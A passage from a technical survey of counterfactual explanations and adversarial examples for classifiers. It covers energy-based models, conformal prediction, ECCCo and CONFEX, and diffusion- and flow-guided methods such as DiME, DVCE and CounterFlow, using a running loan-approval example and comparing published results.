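Ensembles don't remove the problem. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that, under mild assumptions, the uncertainty of ensembles and several related methods settles at a fixed level as a feature grows without limit. The lender's first ensemble would stay near 50% and the second near 100% however far a point moved off the line, so neither level would show how far away the point is.

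### From logits to energy

Another way to extract an estimate of realism from a classifier starts with its logits, the numbers it computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. If f_y(x) is the logit for class y, the conversion is

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x))

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, reinterpret the numerator as an unnormalised density for the input and the class together:

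p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is an unknown constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing over the classes gives a density for the input alone, p(x) = Σₖ exp(f_k(x)) / Z. Dividing the first density by the second gives back the original class probabilities, so the classifier's decisions don't change. The energy is the negative logarithm of the density without the constant:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f_k(x))  and  E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

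Low energy therefore means high density.

Ordinary training leaves this density partly undetermined, because adding the same number to every logit at a given input changes the energy but not the class probabilities. If the lender's score is s, the logits for approval and refusal could be s and 0, or s/2 and −s/2. Both pairs give the same probabilities, decisions and usual training loss. With the first pair, the energy is −0.31 at (0, 0) and −0.69 at (1, 1), so (1, 1) appears more typical. With the second pair, the energies are −0.81 and −0.69, so (0, 0) appears more typical.

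Grathwohl and colleagues settle the undetermined part by training the classifier to model the data's density as well as to classify. Each training step lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. To draw a sample, the sampler usually starts from an earlier sample or noise and takes many small steps towards lower energy, adding a little randomness each time.

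On CIFAR-10, the resulting model classified 92.9% of photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network, and most of that loss came from leaving out a standard component. Energy training made the model's density informative but not reliable. The density ranked a CIFAR-10 photograph above a picture of a house number 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 5% for a normalizing flow. The standard network's highest class probability did so 93% of the time, but it was worse than the density at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of faces (62% against 75%).

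### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a stated rate. The usual version has four steps:

1. Keep n labelled examples out of training, as a calibration set.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the classifier did, such as 1 minus the probability of its true label.
3. Choose an error rate α, and let q be the calibration score whose rank from the bottom is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
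4. For a new input, compute the score each label would have if it were true, and include every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose the lender keeps 99 past applicants for calibration and sets α = 0.1. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. An applicant with a 52% chance of repaying gets the set {repays, defaults}, because the two scores, 0.48 and 0.52, are both below the threshold. An applicant with an 88% chance has scores of 0.12 and 0.88, so the set is just {repays}.

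The stated rate, or coverage, is at least 90%, because the new applicant's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. This holds for any classifier and any data distribution, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. But the coverage is an average, and could be 99% for easy cases and 60% for hard ones. A counterfactual is not exchangeable with the calibration cases, because a search has selected it for its effect on the classifier.

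### ECCCo

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, combine energy and conformal sets in a method called ECCCo. It minimises

L(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ E(x′, y′) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

The first two terms push the input toward the wanted decision y′ while keeping it close to the original. The third lowers the energy for the wanted class by raising its logit. The last is a smoothed version of the conformal set's size, because the actual size changes in whole-number steps and gradient descent can't use it.

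They define a faithful counterfactual as one that could have come from the classifier's own density for the target class. They measure unfaithfulness as the counterfactual's average distance to samples drawn from that density, and implausibility as its average distance to real examples of the target class. For images, they use structural dissimilarity instead of ordinary distance.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared ECCCo with the search methods of Wachter and Schut and with REVISE on three synthetic datasets, three tabular datasets on housing and credit, and two image datasets. A variant, ECCCo+, searches over a few combinations of features that account for most of the variation in the data. The table shows results on California house prices for an ordinary ensemble and for one with energy training. Lower values are better throughout.

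| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Energy-trained: unfaithfulness | Energy-trained: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by 9% compared with Wachter's search, but its counterfactuals were much further from real data. On a credit dataset, its implausibility was 2.13, compared with 0.95 for Wachter's search. With energy training, ECCCo did better than Wachter's search on both measures. REVISE was then about as faithful as ECCCo, even though it uses a separate VAE to make its counterfactuals realistic.

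Nearly all of ECCCo's effect comes from the energy term. Without it, the scores for the ordinary ensemble were 4.03 and 1.12, almost the same as Wachter's. Without the conformal term, the ensemble's scores were 3.70 and 1.94.

The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo because it scores explanations by their closeness to low-energy samples, and ECCCo minimises energy. For ordinary classifiers, the measure also depends on the undetermined part of the energy, so a low score is weak evidence that an explanation reflects anything the classifier learned from the data.

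### What CONFEX guarantees

*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses the conformal set as a hard constraint instead of a penalty. It searches for the nearest input whose conformal set contains only the wanted label. It writes the classifier and the constraint as linear equations and inequalities, some with whole-number variables, and a solver then finds the nearest solution if one exists. This works for ReLU networks, decision trees and random forests.

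With a single threshold for all inputs, this search can still end in a region with no data, because the conformal guarantee doesn't cover points selected by the search. Guaranteeing coverage at every individual point would solve this, but that is impossible for continuous features without assumptions about the data, so Bilkhoo and colleagues calibrate locally.

In one version, the threshold for a candidate depends only on the calibration cases within a distance h of it, plus one imaginary case with an infinite score. If α = 0.1 and there are fewer than nine calibration cases within h, the threshold is infinite, so the prediction set contains every label and the search must reject the candidate. Local calibration therefore also sets a minimum density of calibration cases around any accepted candidate.

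That version is too slow for large calibration sets. The practical version, CONFEX-Tree, repeatedly splits the calibration cases into boxes until no feature varies by h or more within a box, then stores one threshold per box. It rejects candidates that fall too far from the middle of a box's cases.

For a real case drawn at random from a box, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not cover the point that the search returns, or the cases in the box whose set has only one label. For example, if the sets contain the true label for 95 of 100 applicants in a box, and the five errors are all on the side nearest to the refused applicants, a search for the nearest approval will return a point on that side.

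Bilkhoo and colleagues could not measure coverage on generated counterfactuals, which have no known true label, so they instead used the nearest real test case whose prediction set contained only the wanted label. The single threshold missed the target coverage, while local thresholds with a small h met it or came close. This supports local calibration, but they did not test coverage on the generated points.

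On the California data, CONFEX-Tree scored 0.72 on a measure of plausibility where higher is better. The single-threshold version scored 0.36, Wachter's search 0.47, ECCCo −0.61 and Schut's search −0.98. The comparison somewhat favors CONFEX-Tree, because Bilkhoo and colleagues report its results at the value of h that gave it the best plausibility and ran Schut's search on one network instead of an ensemble. The solver will also scale poorly to very large models.

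### Plausibility against faithfulness

One argument against separate generative models is that an explanation can reflect the generative model instead of the classifier. For example, Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's search returned an image almost identical to the 9, Schut's returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which uses a VAE, returned a convincing 7. The network gave all three images a high probability of being a 7. Someone who saw only the REVISE image would think the network recognises sevens much as people do, but the convincing shape came from the VAE. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly warns that an external encoder may bias an explanation if it isn't aligned with the classifier.

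The lender's case partly supports this argument. A search confined to the line returns (1, 1) whether k is 5, −5 or 50, so the explanation does not show the steep slope across the line. But a generator fitted to all applicants hides only defects off its estimated manifold, so errors on the line, such as the faulty threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example, stay visible.

A constraint taken from the classifier reveals the slope, but the counterfactual it produces can be useless as advice. Suppose a search for the applicant at (0, 0) minimises the squared distance plus the energy for approval, which is −s. The best point is (−2, 2.5), which is 64 standard deviations off the line, yet the classifier gives this applicant a probability of repayment close to 1. Where a classifier makes wrong predictions with high confidence far from its data, lowering the energy moves the search towards those predictions.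 Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way unless they also penalise extreme energies.

The ECCCo paper concludes that its counterfactuals are plausible if and only if the classifier has learned a realistic picture of the data, so implausible ones would identify untrustworthy models. But in the paper's own results on the California data, the ordinary ensemble was slightly more accurate than the energy-trained one (88% against 86%), even though its counterfactuals were far less plausible. The ordinary ensemble was also more accurate on handwritten digits (95% against 90%). Implausible counterfactuals may therefore reveal little about a model's errors on real inputs, though they are more relevant where an attacker can submit any input.

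Some researchers make realism part of the definition of faithfulness. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires a faithful counterfactual to lie on the data manifold, to have neighbours there with the same decision, and to differ from the original in the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. For the lender, the first and third conditions conflict, because the cosine of the angle between the line and the perpendicular direction is 0.11 and the definition requires about 1. The paper notes that nobody can check these conditions directly for images, so it tests instead whether the counterfactual also changes the decision of a retrained classifier. That test filters out quirks of one set of weights, but an auditor may be looking for those quirks.

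A high faithfulness score doesn't show that the generator is reliable. *GRAIL* (2026), which presents a method for explaining decisions about time series, reports that its generator's uncertainty was miscalibrated on the same data for which its explanations scored as most faithful.

An applicant who asks what to change needs a realistic answer, so (1, 1) is the right one, even though it doesn't reveal k. The classifier's developer has reason to run both searches. If the results differ as widely as (1, 1) and (−2, 2.5), the classifier's confidence doesn't indicate whether a point is realistic. The developer can then retrain the classifier, for example with the method in *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which aims to make faithful counterfactuals plausible as well.

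## Steering diffusion and flow models

A search can also use a diffusion model to repair its candidates as it goes. It adds noise to the input, and the classifier influences what the diffusion model puts back as it removes the noise. This method doesn't need a short latent code or a density threshold. Many recent methods for counterfactual images and several adversarial attacks work this way. Flow models replace the noisy steps with a smooth path from one input to another.

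### Guided denoising

The program first mixes the input x with random noise ε:

z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α is 1 for a clean input and falls towards 0 as the noise increases. Apart from the rescaling, this adds noise with standard deviation σ = √((1 − α)/α) to x.

The model then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step it predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for a slightly cleaner version of z, and the program draws the next z from a normal distribution with those values. To steer the result towards a wanted class y′, the program shifts the mean to

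μ + Σ · ∇ log p(y′ | z)

where the gradient ∇ comes from the classifier. The shift follows from Bayes' rule, which gives

∇ log p(z | y′) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(y′ | z)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which points towards regions where the data is denser, and the classifier supplies the second. Counterfactual methods also subtract the gradient of the distance to the original input, which keeps the result close to it.

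The incomes of the lender's applicants have a standard deviation of 1 along the line x₂ = x₁ and 0.05 across it. Given a record with added noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible denoiser returns the average of all the real applicants who could have produced it. This keeps a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the record's position along the line and a fraction 0.05²/(0.05² + σ²) of its deviation from the line.

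| Noise σ | Position along the line kept | Deviation from the line kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.03% |

The adversarial example at (−0.10, 0.12) is 0.155 off the line. After adding noise with σ = 0.3 and denoising, it is only 0.004 off on average, and its score falls from 0 to −0.96, so the lender refuses the applicant again. With σ = 0.01, the adversarial change remains almost intact. With σ = 3, the change disappears, but so does most of the information about the applicant. An income of 2 becomes 0.2 on average, and individual results vary almost as widely as the whole population. The noise therefore has to be larger than the data's scatter around the manifold but smaller than the differences worth preserving.

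Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, measured this trade-off on photographs of faces. Their method, DiME, edits a photograph to change whether a classifier detects a smile. They divided the noise scale into 200 steps and started denoising from different points on it. The table includes the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the features that an image-recognition network computes from generated and real images. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

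| Starting step | Decision changed | FID | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.4% | 20.2 | 0.041 |
| 60 | 97.9% | 20.9 | 0.043 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 23.2 | 0.048 |

The strength of the guidance involves a similar choice, since guided denoising can still end off the manifold when the guidance is strong. When Jeanneret and colleagues raised the classifier's weight from 8 to 15, the share of changed decisions rose from 80.1% to 97.7%, but the FID worsened from 22.9 to 25.9. They explain that a strong gradient adds noise of a kind the diffusion model doesn't recognise and turns into visible artefacts, which may coincide with patterns that affect the classifier.

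### Why the classifier needs a clean image

The formula applies the classifier to z, which is noisy, but most classifiers are trained only on clean images. When Jeanneret and colleagues took the gradient on the noisy image, only 19.7% of decisions changed, compared with 8.6% when they added and removed noise without guidance. Reusing the gradient at the original photograph changed 70.0% of decisions. This avoided the noise but ignored the changes already made to the image.

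DiME reached 97.9% by producing a clean image for the classifier at every step. It runs a second, unguided denoising process from the current z to the end, applies the classifier to the result, and uses that gradient for one guided step, then repeats the process from the new z. Starting from step 60, this takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, which matches the roughly 1,800 model uses per explanation that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

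Backpropagating through the inner process would take too much memory, so DiME instead treats the clean image x and the noisy image z as linked by the noising formula, z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, with ε fixed. The gradient with respect to z is then the gradient with respect to x divided by √α.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, confirmed the need for a clean image by testing a related method on ImageNet. They applied two ordinary classifiers, ConvNeXt and Swin, to an estimate of the clean image, and 95% and 90% of the results reached the target class. When they applied the same classifiers to the noisy image instead, the shares fell to 37% and 35%. The shares barely fell for two other classifiers whose training had included noisy images.

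DiME's images were far more realistic than those of DiVE, an earlier VAE-based method, with an FID for smiles of 3.2 compared with 29.4. But DiME was only slightly better at exposing the associations in the data. Jeanneret and colleagues measured how strongly each labelled facial attribute correlates with smiling, both in the data and in the changes each method made. The discrepancies between the two totalled 2.30 for DiME and 2.36 for DiVE.

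### Faster estimates and local changes

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, removed DiME's inner loop. A diffusion model predicts the noise in z, so one can solve the noising formula for the clean image in a single step:

x̂ = (z − √(1 − α) · ε̂) / √α

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. The number of uses of the model then grows with the number of steps, and no longer with its square. FastDiME, as they call the method, is about 20 times faster than comparable methods.

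The estimate x̂ is the average of all the clean images that could have led to z, whereas DiME's inner loop draws one of them at random. In a two-dimensional test with 100 runs, using the average gave steadier gradients and reached the target class sooner. But an average of realistic images can be unrealistic, especially at high noise levels, where the possible images differ widely, so the classifier may receive a blurry image.

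FastDiME also restricts where the image may change. After a few steps, it compares x̂ with the original, marks the places where they differ most, and restores the original everywhere else. Weng and colleagues use this to remove a pacemaker from a chest X-ray without changing the patient's anatomy. If another classifier's diagnosis then changes, that classifier was relying on the pacemaker. *MaskDiME* (2026) refines the idea with two masks that follow the classifier's gradients and adapt during denoising, and needs no additional training.

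A mask works well for a local feature such as a pacemaker or a smile, but it can push a counterfactual off the manifold when features vary together. In the lender example, suppose a mask fixes declared income at 0 and lets only banked income change. The nearest approval is then at (0, 0.2), which is 2.8 standard deviations off the line because the two incomes normally change together. Sevellec and colleagues left MaskDiME out of their comparison because the changes they wanted could affect the whole image.

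Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie's ACE (2023) first runs an adversarial attack on the classifier, then passes the attacked image through the diffusion model, which removes the parts that look like noise. The attack takes this denoising into account, so the change it finds must survive that step.

For the lender, with σ = 0.3 and the average denoiser, the nearest input that is still approved after denoising is at about (0.75, 1.29). That point is far off the line, but denoising moves it to (0.93, 0.94), close to the sensible answer of (1, 1). The attack still exploits the steep slope across the line, but only slightly, because denoising removes most of the movement off the line.

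ACE then marks the region that changed and regenerates the image so that everything outside that region matches the original. Weng and colleagues object that the classifier does not guide this last stage, so its decision could change back. ACE is also slow because every step of the attack requires computing gradients through the denoising process.

### DVCE's borrowed classifier

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduces DVCE, a method that starts halfway along the noise scale and uses the one-step estimate of the clean image. DVCE also rescales the classifier and distance gradients to a standard length, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers.

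Unlike DiME, DVCE backpropagates the gradient through the denoiser, which filters it much as a decoder does in a latent search. For the lender at σ = 0.3, the angle between the score's gradient and the line is 84 degrees before filtering and 15 degrees after. The filter weakens as the noise decreases. At σ = 0.02, which is less than the data's scatter, the denoiser passes 86% of the component perpendicular to the line. This may be one reason Augustin and colleagues still got tiny, meaningless changes from ordinary classifiers, similar to adversarial examples.

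To get visible changes, DVCE uses the gradient of a second classifier that has had adversarial training, because the gradients of such robust classifiers tend to resemble recognisable features. Let v be the gradient of the classifier being explained and w that of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it follows the direction closest to w within a cone of directions at most 30 degrees from v.

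In a space with many thousands of dimensions, two unrelated gradients are nearly perpendicular, and DVCE then follows roughly 0.87v + 0.5w. The explained classifier has the larger weight, but the robust classifier can still have more influence after denoising. Suppose the lender borrows a robust classifier whose gradient points along the line. The lender's own gradient points mostly across the line, and the denoiser removes that part. Along the line, the mixture moves more than five times as fast as the lender's gradient would alone, and 84% of that movement comes from the borrowed classifier.

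Augustin and colleagues point out that every direction in the cone raises the explained classifier's probability for the wanted class, which is true of small steps before denoising. But the borrowed part of the mixture is perpendicular to v, so on its own it has almost no effect on that probability. If the denoiser removes most of v, what remains in the picture is no longer guaranteed to raise the probability.

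Väth and colleagues tested this directly by using DVCE to explain an untrained network with random weights. The network never assigned the resulting counterfactuals to the target class, but five other classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of them to it. DVCE had therefore added recognisable class features that the explained network had not learned. Without the borrowed gradient, the five classifiers' shares fell to between 0% and 4%.

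The borrowed gradient had just as clear an effect on a real classifier, ConvNeXt. When DVCE used the gradient to explain ConvNeXt, four other classifiers assigned the wanted class to 28% to 54% of the results. Without it, they assigned that class to only 1% to 20%, although ConvNeXt still did so for 83%. The features that the other classifiers responded to came largely from the classifier that supplied the gradient. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, that the auxiliary classifier confounds DVCE's explanations.

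Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every result that the explained classifier rejects. This would catch the random network, but it wouldn't reveal where the features in an accepted image came from. A better control would be to run the method with the robust classifier alone and compare the images. Only the differences would be evidence about the explained classifier specifically. In Augustin and colleagues' own study, 20 people judged 62% of DVCE's changes meaningful. That result doesn't resolve where the features come from when a second classifier guides the method, because the explained classifier was already robust and needed no gradient from another.

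### Doing without the robust classifier

Farid and colleagues use a diffusion model that runs in the latent space of an autoencoder and can generate images of a specified class. The difference between its noise predictions with and without the class specified serves as a built-in classifier. They divide the latent representation into patches and, in each patch, compare this difference with the gradient of the classifier being explained. They set the gradient to zero in patches where the angle between the two is too large.

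The guidance that remains after filtering all comes from the classifier being explained, which is an improvement on DVCE. But the diffusion model still determines which parts of that guidance are kept. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them and the diffusion model doesn't associate water with the word "boat", the filter could remove the feature a developer needs to see.

Farid and colleagues also followed the classifier's gradient in the autoencoder's latent space without a diffusion model, but this produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Running the diffusion model in that space produced more meaningful ones. An accurate enough autoencoder can evidently reproduce adversarial noise as well as images, so a latent space alone does not guarantee a realistic result.

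Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, choose which region to edit by highlighting the pixels behind the classifier's decision. They then prune the classifier's adversarial gradient and combine it with latent diffusion. Oueslati and colleagues do not use an external classifier. Their diffusion model contains a layer of named concepts, such as facial attributes, and the user changes the picture by switching a concept on or off. The edits are easy to interpret, but they explain the classifier inside the diffusion model, not one that a bank or hospital already uses.

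### Flow matching

Flow matching is a simple way to train a continuous normalizing flow, whose learned velocities move an input between time 0 and time 1. The program takes a starting point x₀ and an endpoint x₁, picks a random time t, and computes the point on the straight line between them:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

It then trains the model to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ at xₜ. The paths between many pairs pass near any given point, so the model learns their average velocity. After training, a numerical solver follows the learned velocities in small steps, with no randomness.

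LeapFactual (Cao et al., 2025) uses a flow between random noise and the latent codes of a VAE. As Sevellec and colleagues describe it, the method encodes the input, runs the flow backwards to noise conditioned on the original class, then runs it forwards conditioned on the target class. It repeats these steps as many times as the dataset requires, each time decoding the result and running the classifier on it.

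A leap preserves an input's position relative to its class. In the lender example, an applicant with an income of 0 is at the 54th percentile of those who don't repay. With a perfect flow along the lender's line, one complete leap takes this applicant to the 54th percentile of those who do repay, at an income of about 1.27. The result is a typical member of the new class, but it is further away than necessary because an income of 1 would have been enough.

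CounterFlow, by Sevellec and colleagues, learns a flow from images of one class to images of another without passing through noise. In each training step, it picks two classes at random, takes 256 images that the classifier assigns to each, and pairs every image of the first class with the most similar image of the second. It measures similarity with a VAE's encoder, which is needed only during training.

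In the lender example, this pairing links a refused applicant to one of the lowest-earning approved applicants in the batch, so the path ends nearer to the boundary than LeapFactual's. The classes come from the classifier's predictions, so the endpoints can include applicants the lender wrongly approves, such as the one at (0.85, 0.90).

The loss for each pair has two terms:

‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + λ · t · L(f(xₜ + δ · v), y₁)

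Here v is the predicted velocity at xₜ, given both classes, and δ is a small time step of 0.05. The first term is ordinary flow matching. The second applies the classifier f slightly further along the path and penalises predictions other than the target class y₁. The factor t gives this penalty more weight towards the end of the path.

On CIFAR-10, CounterFlow produced the desired decision every time. Its FID against real images of the target class was 62.5, compared with 115.0 for C3LT, an earlier GAN-based method. FastDiME succeeded in only 16% of cases and needed about 900 times as much computation. The comparison probably understates FastDiME's performance, because it used existing diffusion models trained on natural images, while CounterFlow was trained on CIFAR-10.

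Sevellec and colleagues also varied the parts of the method. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Wanted decision | FID, target class |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (λ = 0.1) | 100% | 62.5 |
| Random pairing | 99.9% | 63.3 |
| No classifier term | 68.9% | 67.6 |
| Classifier term only | 48.9% | 444.9 |
| Flow not told the two classes | 8.6% | 121.7 |

With only the classifier term, the images drifted far from any real data, and more than half failed even when scored by the same classifier. The pairing had less effect than one might expect. It mainly kept results closer to the source class (FID 117.0 with pairing, 125.1 without).

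CounterFlow's images could be realistic without explaining the classifier. In most of the paths that Sevellec and colleagues show, the decision changes early, and the rest of the path reflects the data, making the image a more convincing example of its new class. They also impaired the classifier by leaving out a step that standardises its inputs, which lowered its accuracy to 86.3%. The counterfactuals still succeeded every time, with an FID of 64.0. Sevellec and colleagues count this as a strength, since the method doesn't need an accurate classifier. But the FIDs for the sound and impaired classifiers would also be similar if neither classifier had much influence on the images. Comparing the two sets of images one by one would help show whether that is the case.

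CounterFlow also requires heavy computation for training before it can generate each explanation with little computation. Training on CIFAR-10 took 400,000 steps. The classifier supplies both the labels and part of the loss, so a new classifier requires a new flow, whereas DiME and DVCE can use one diffusion model for many classifiers. Sevellec and colleagues have tested CounterFlow only on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, whose images are at most 32 pixels wide.

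### Adversarial examples as samples

An attacker can use the same models to make adversarial examples. AdvPP, the method in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023), defines a probability distribution for such inputs and draws samples from it:

p(x) ∝ exp(−c · L(f(x), wrong label)) · q(x | original)

The first factor is large when the classifier gives the wrong label, and c sets how much this counts. The second is large when x means the same as the original. Multiplying them favours inputs for which both are large, since the product is small if either factor is near zero.

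AdvPP obtains q from a diffusion model that it trains or fine-tunes on the original image. The model learns which variations of that image are natural, so a change of posture may lower an input's probability under q less than altering a few pixels would. If q were instead an isotropic Gaussian centred on the original, the most probable inputs would be those found by an ordinary attack that penalizes squared distance.

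For the applicant at (0, 0), suppose q has a standard deviation of 0.3 along the line and 0.05 across it. The most probable approved point is then about (0.23, 0.38), which is 2.2 of the smaller standard deviations off the line. A round q, with equal spread in every direction, would give (−0.10, 0.12), which is 3.1 of them off the line. The first point is more realistic than the second but still adversarial. AdvPP also takes its gradients from an adversarially trained classifier, so the question about DVCE's borrowed features applies here too.

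ACA (Chen et al., 2023) searches for a single point. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks on people, it maps an image into the latent space of a diffusion model and changes the latent code along a low-dimensional manifold there. An exact gradient would have to pass through every denoising step, so ACA uses an approximation that skips them.

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) starts from pure noise. Its diffusion model steers the image towards the true label, while the attacked classifier's gradient pushes it slightly towards the wrong one after each denoising step. To make the result resemble a particular photograph, the method finds the parts that matter most to the classifier and blends them in, with matching noise, at every step. It repeats the whole process several times, using the classifier's gradient on the finished image to adjust the initial noise for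 the next run.

When attacking classifiers, ScoreAdv computes the gradient at each step on the noisy image, an approach that worked badly for DiME. It also adjusts the initial noise using a clean image, which may compensate for this.

Examples that Huang and Tang prepared on ResNet-50 with their attack, ScoreAdv, fooled ResNet-50 itself 97.6% of the time and nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. The corresponding rates were 94.4% and 23.8% for an ordinary pixel search, and 92.1% and 49.7% for AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion-based attack. Most of the improvement in transfer therefore came with the move to diffusion models, and ScoreAdv added little here. Its lead over AdvDiff was larger for examples prepared on VGG-19 (50.9% against 43.7%).

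These rates include every image that the classifier gives the wrong label chosen by the attacker. The diffusion model steers images towards the true class, but some may actually show a different class, as in Zhao and colleagues' search.

### Does closeness to the manifold explain transfer?

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* applies a correction during an ordinary pixel search. An operator P modifies each candidate x + δ before the substitute classifier evaluates it, so the search raises the loss on P(x + δ). P is meant to remove the off-manifold part of the change δ. The method also learns a starting point for the search that works on several slightly altered copies of the substitute.

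The average success rate on 12 other models rose from 22.5% to 39.3% across 16 combinations of existing attacks, with ResNet-50 as the substitute. For the simplest attack, the rate rose from 15.2% to 20.0% with the learned starting point alone, 20.2% with the operator alone, and 28.6% with both.

The default operator shrinks the image to 90% of its size and then enlarges it again. The paper compares this with six other operators, including one that reduces the number of distinct brightness levels. All the figures below include the learned starting point.

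| Operator | Average success on other models |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| Neural network trained to remove noise | 21.3% |
| Compact diffusion model (OFA-S) | 25.4% |
| Filter for fine detail | 25.9% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.6% |
| Resizing | 28.6% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 32.7% |
| Tiny-SD, another diffusion model | 33.1% |

The two best results come from diffusion models, which supports the paper's account, but the rest of the table doesn't fit it. Resizing uses no information about which images are realistic, and would turn television static into slightly smoother static. The denoising network learned from data, so it should be a better guide to the manifold, yet it helped least. A diffusion model also did worse than resizing.

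A simpler explanation is that any operator that disturbs small details forces the search to find a change that doesn't depend on them, and such a change is less tied to the peculiarities of one classifier. The paper lists random resizing among the established ways to stop an attack from overfitting to its substitute model, and those methods don't rely on a manifold.

An operator can disrupt an attack without bringing the input back to the data, as in the lender example. Rounding both incomes to the nearest 0.1 moves the adversarial example from (−0.10, 0.12) to (−0.1, 0.1). Its score drops from 0 to −0.1, so the attack fails, but the point is still 2.8 standard deviations off the line.

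The method also returns x + δ, not P(x + δ), so the operator influences the search but nothing projects the final image onto the estimated manifold. Diffusion models may help for the same reason resizing does, by disturbing the input, only more thoroughly, or they may help because they have learned what images look like. Success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. To test them, a researcher could use images generated by a known program, such as Stutz and colleagues' letters, measure how far each operator's final examples lie from the manifold, and check whether the closest ones transfer best.

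## Checking whether the outputs are realistic

A constraint keeps a search close to an estimated manifold, which differs from the data manifold, so someone has to check what the search returns. There are four things to check:

- whether the output changes the classifier's decision;
- whether its true label is what the method claims;
- whether it resembles the data;
- whether a person finds it natural.

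Different checks can give different answers for the same output. The lender's classifier approves an applicant just beyond (−0.10, 0.12). This applicant would not repay, and their two income figures differ more than real ones do. A loan officer who doesn't know how closely the figures usually agree might still see nothing odd in the record. The applicant at (0.85, 0.90) has an ordinary record, but approving them is a mistake.

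In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five programs that generate images a classifier gets wrong. They paid 220 people to say which class, if any, each image showed. Two people saw each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed. They also applied two automatic checks, which reject images that a VAE reconstructs badly. The answers differed greatly. The table shows four of the results, and its last column gives the share of recognisable images that still showed their original class.

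| Images and how the program changed them | Passed the automatic checks | Recognisable to people | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, patches and lighting | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| House numbers, latent search | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers, redrawn from outlines | 0–1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet photographs, latent search | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The latent search started with a 5 every time and produced convincing house numbers. However, people read 91% of the recognisable ones as a digit other than 5, so the classifier may well have been right about them. Of 100 images that supposedly exposed a classifier error, people confirmed the error in only about six.

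The redrawn house numbers were black and white. Most people could read them, but the VAEs reconstructed them badly because their training data contained nothing similar. On ImageNet the checks made the opposite error and accepted images that people saw as incoherent patches, because the VAEs had learned so many small visual details that they could reconstruct them. Riccio and Tonella also point out that a recognisable image need not be realistic, since people can still recognise a dog in a heavily edited photograph.

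### Distance to real records

The simplest measure of realism is the average distance from an output to its k nearest real records. Bilkhoo and colleagues report a variant for counterfactuals, the average distance to the closest 10% of records in the target class. Both measures depend on the scale of each feature and penalise real but rare cases.

The local outlier factor corrects for rarity by comparing a point with its neighbours. *ElliCE* (2026), which presents a method for generating counterfactuals, uses it to measure plausibility. The calculation has three steps:

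1. For each of the point's k nearest records, take the distance to the point or the record's distance to its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger.
2. Average these distances and take the inverse, which gives the point's local density.
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by that of the point.

A score near 1 means the point is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher score means it is more isolated. The next table gives rough values for the lender, assuming 1,000 past applicants and k = 5.

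| Applicant | Average distance to neighbours | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), average income | 0.02 | 1 |
| (−0.10, 0.12), adversarial | 0.08 | 2 |
| (2, 2), high income | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| (3, 3), very high income | 1.4 | over 4 |

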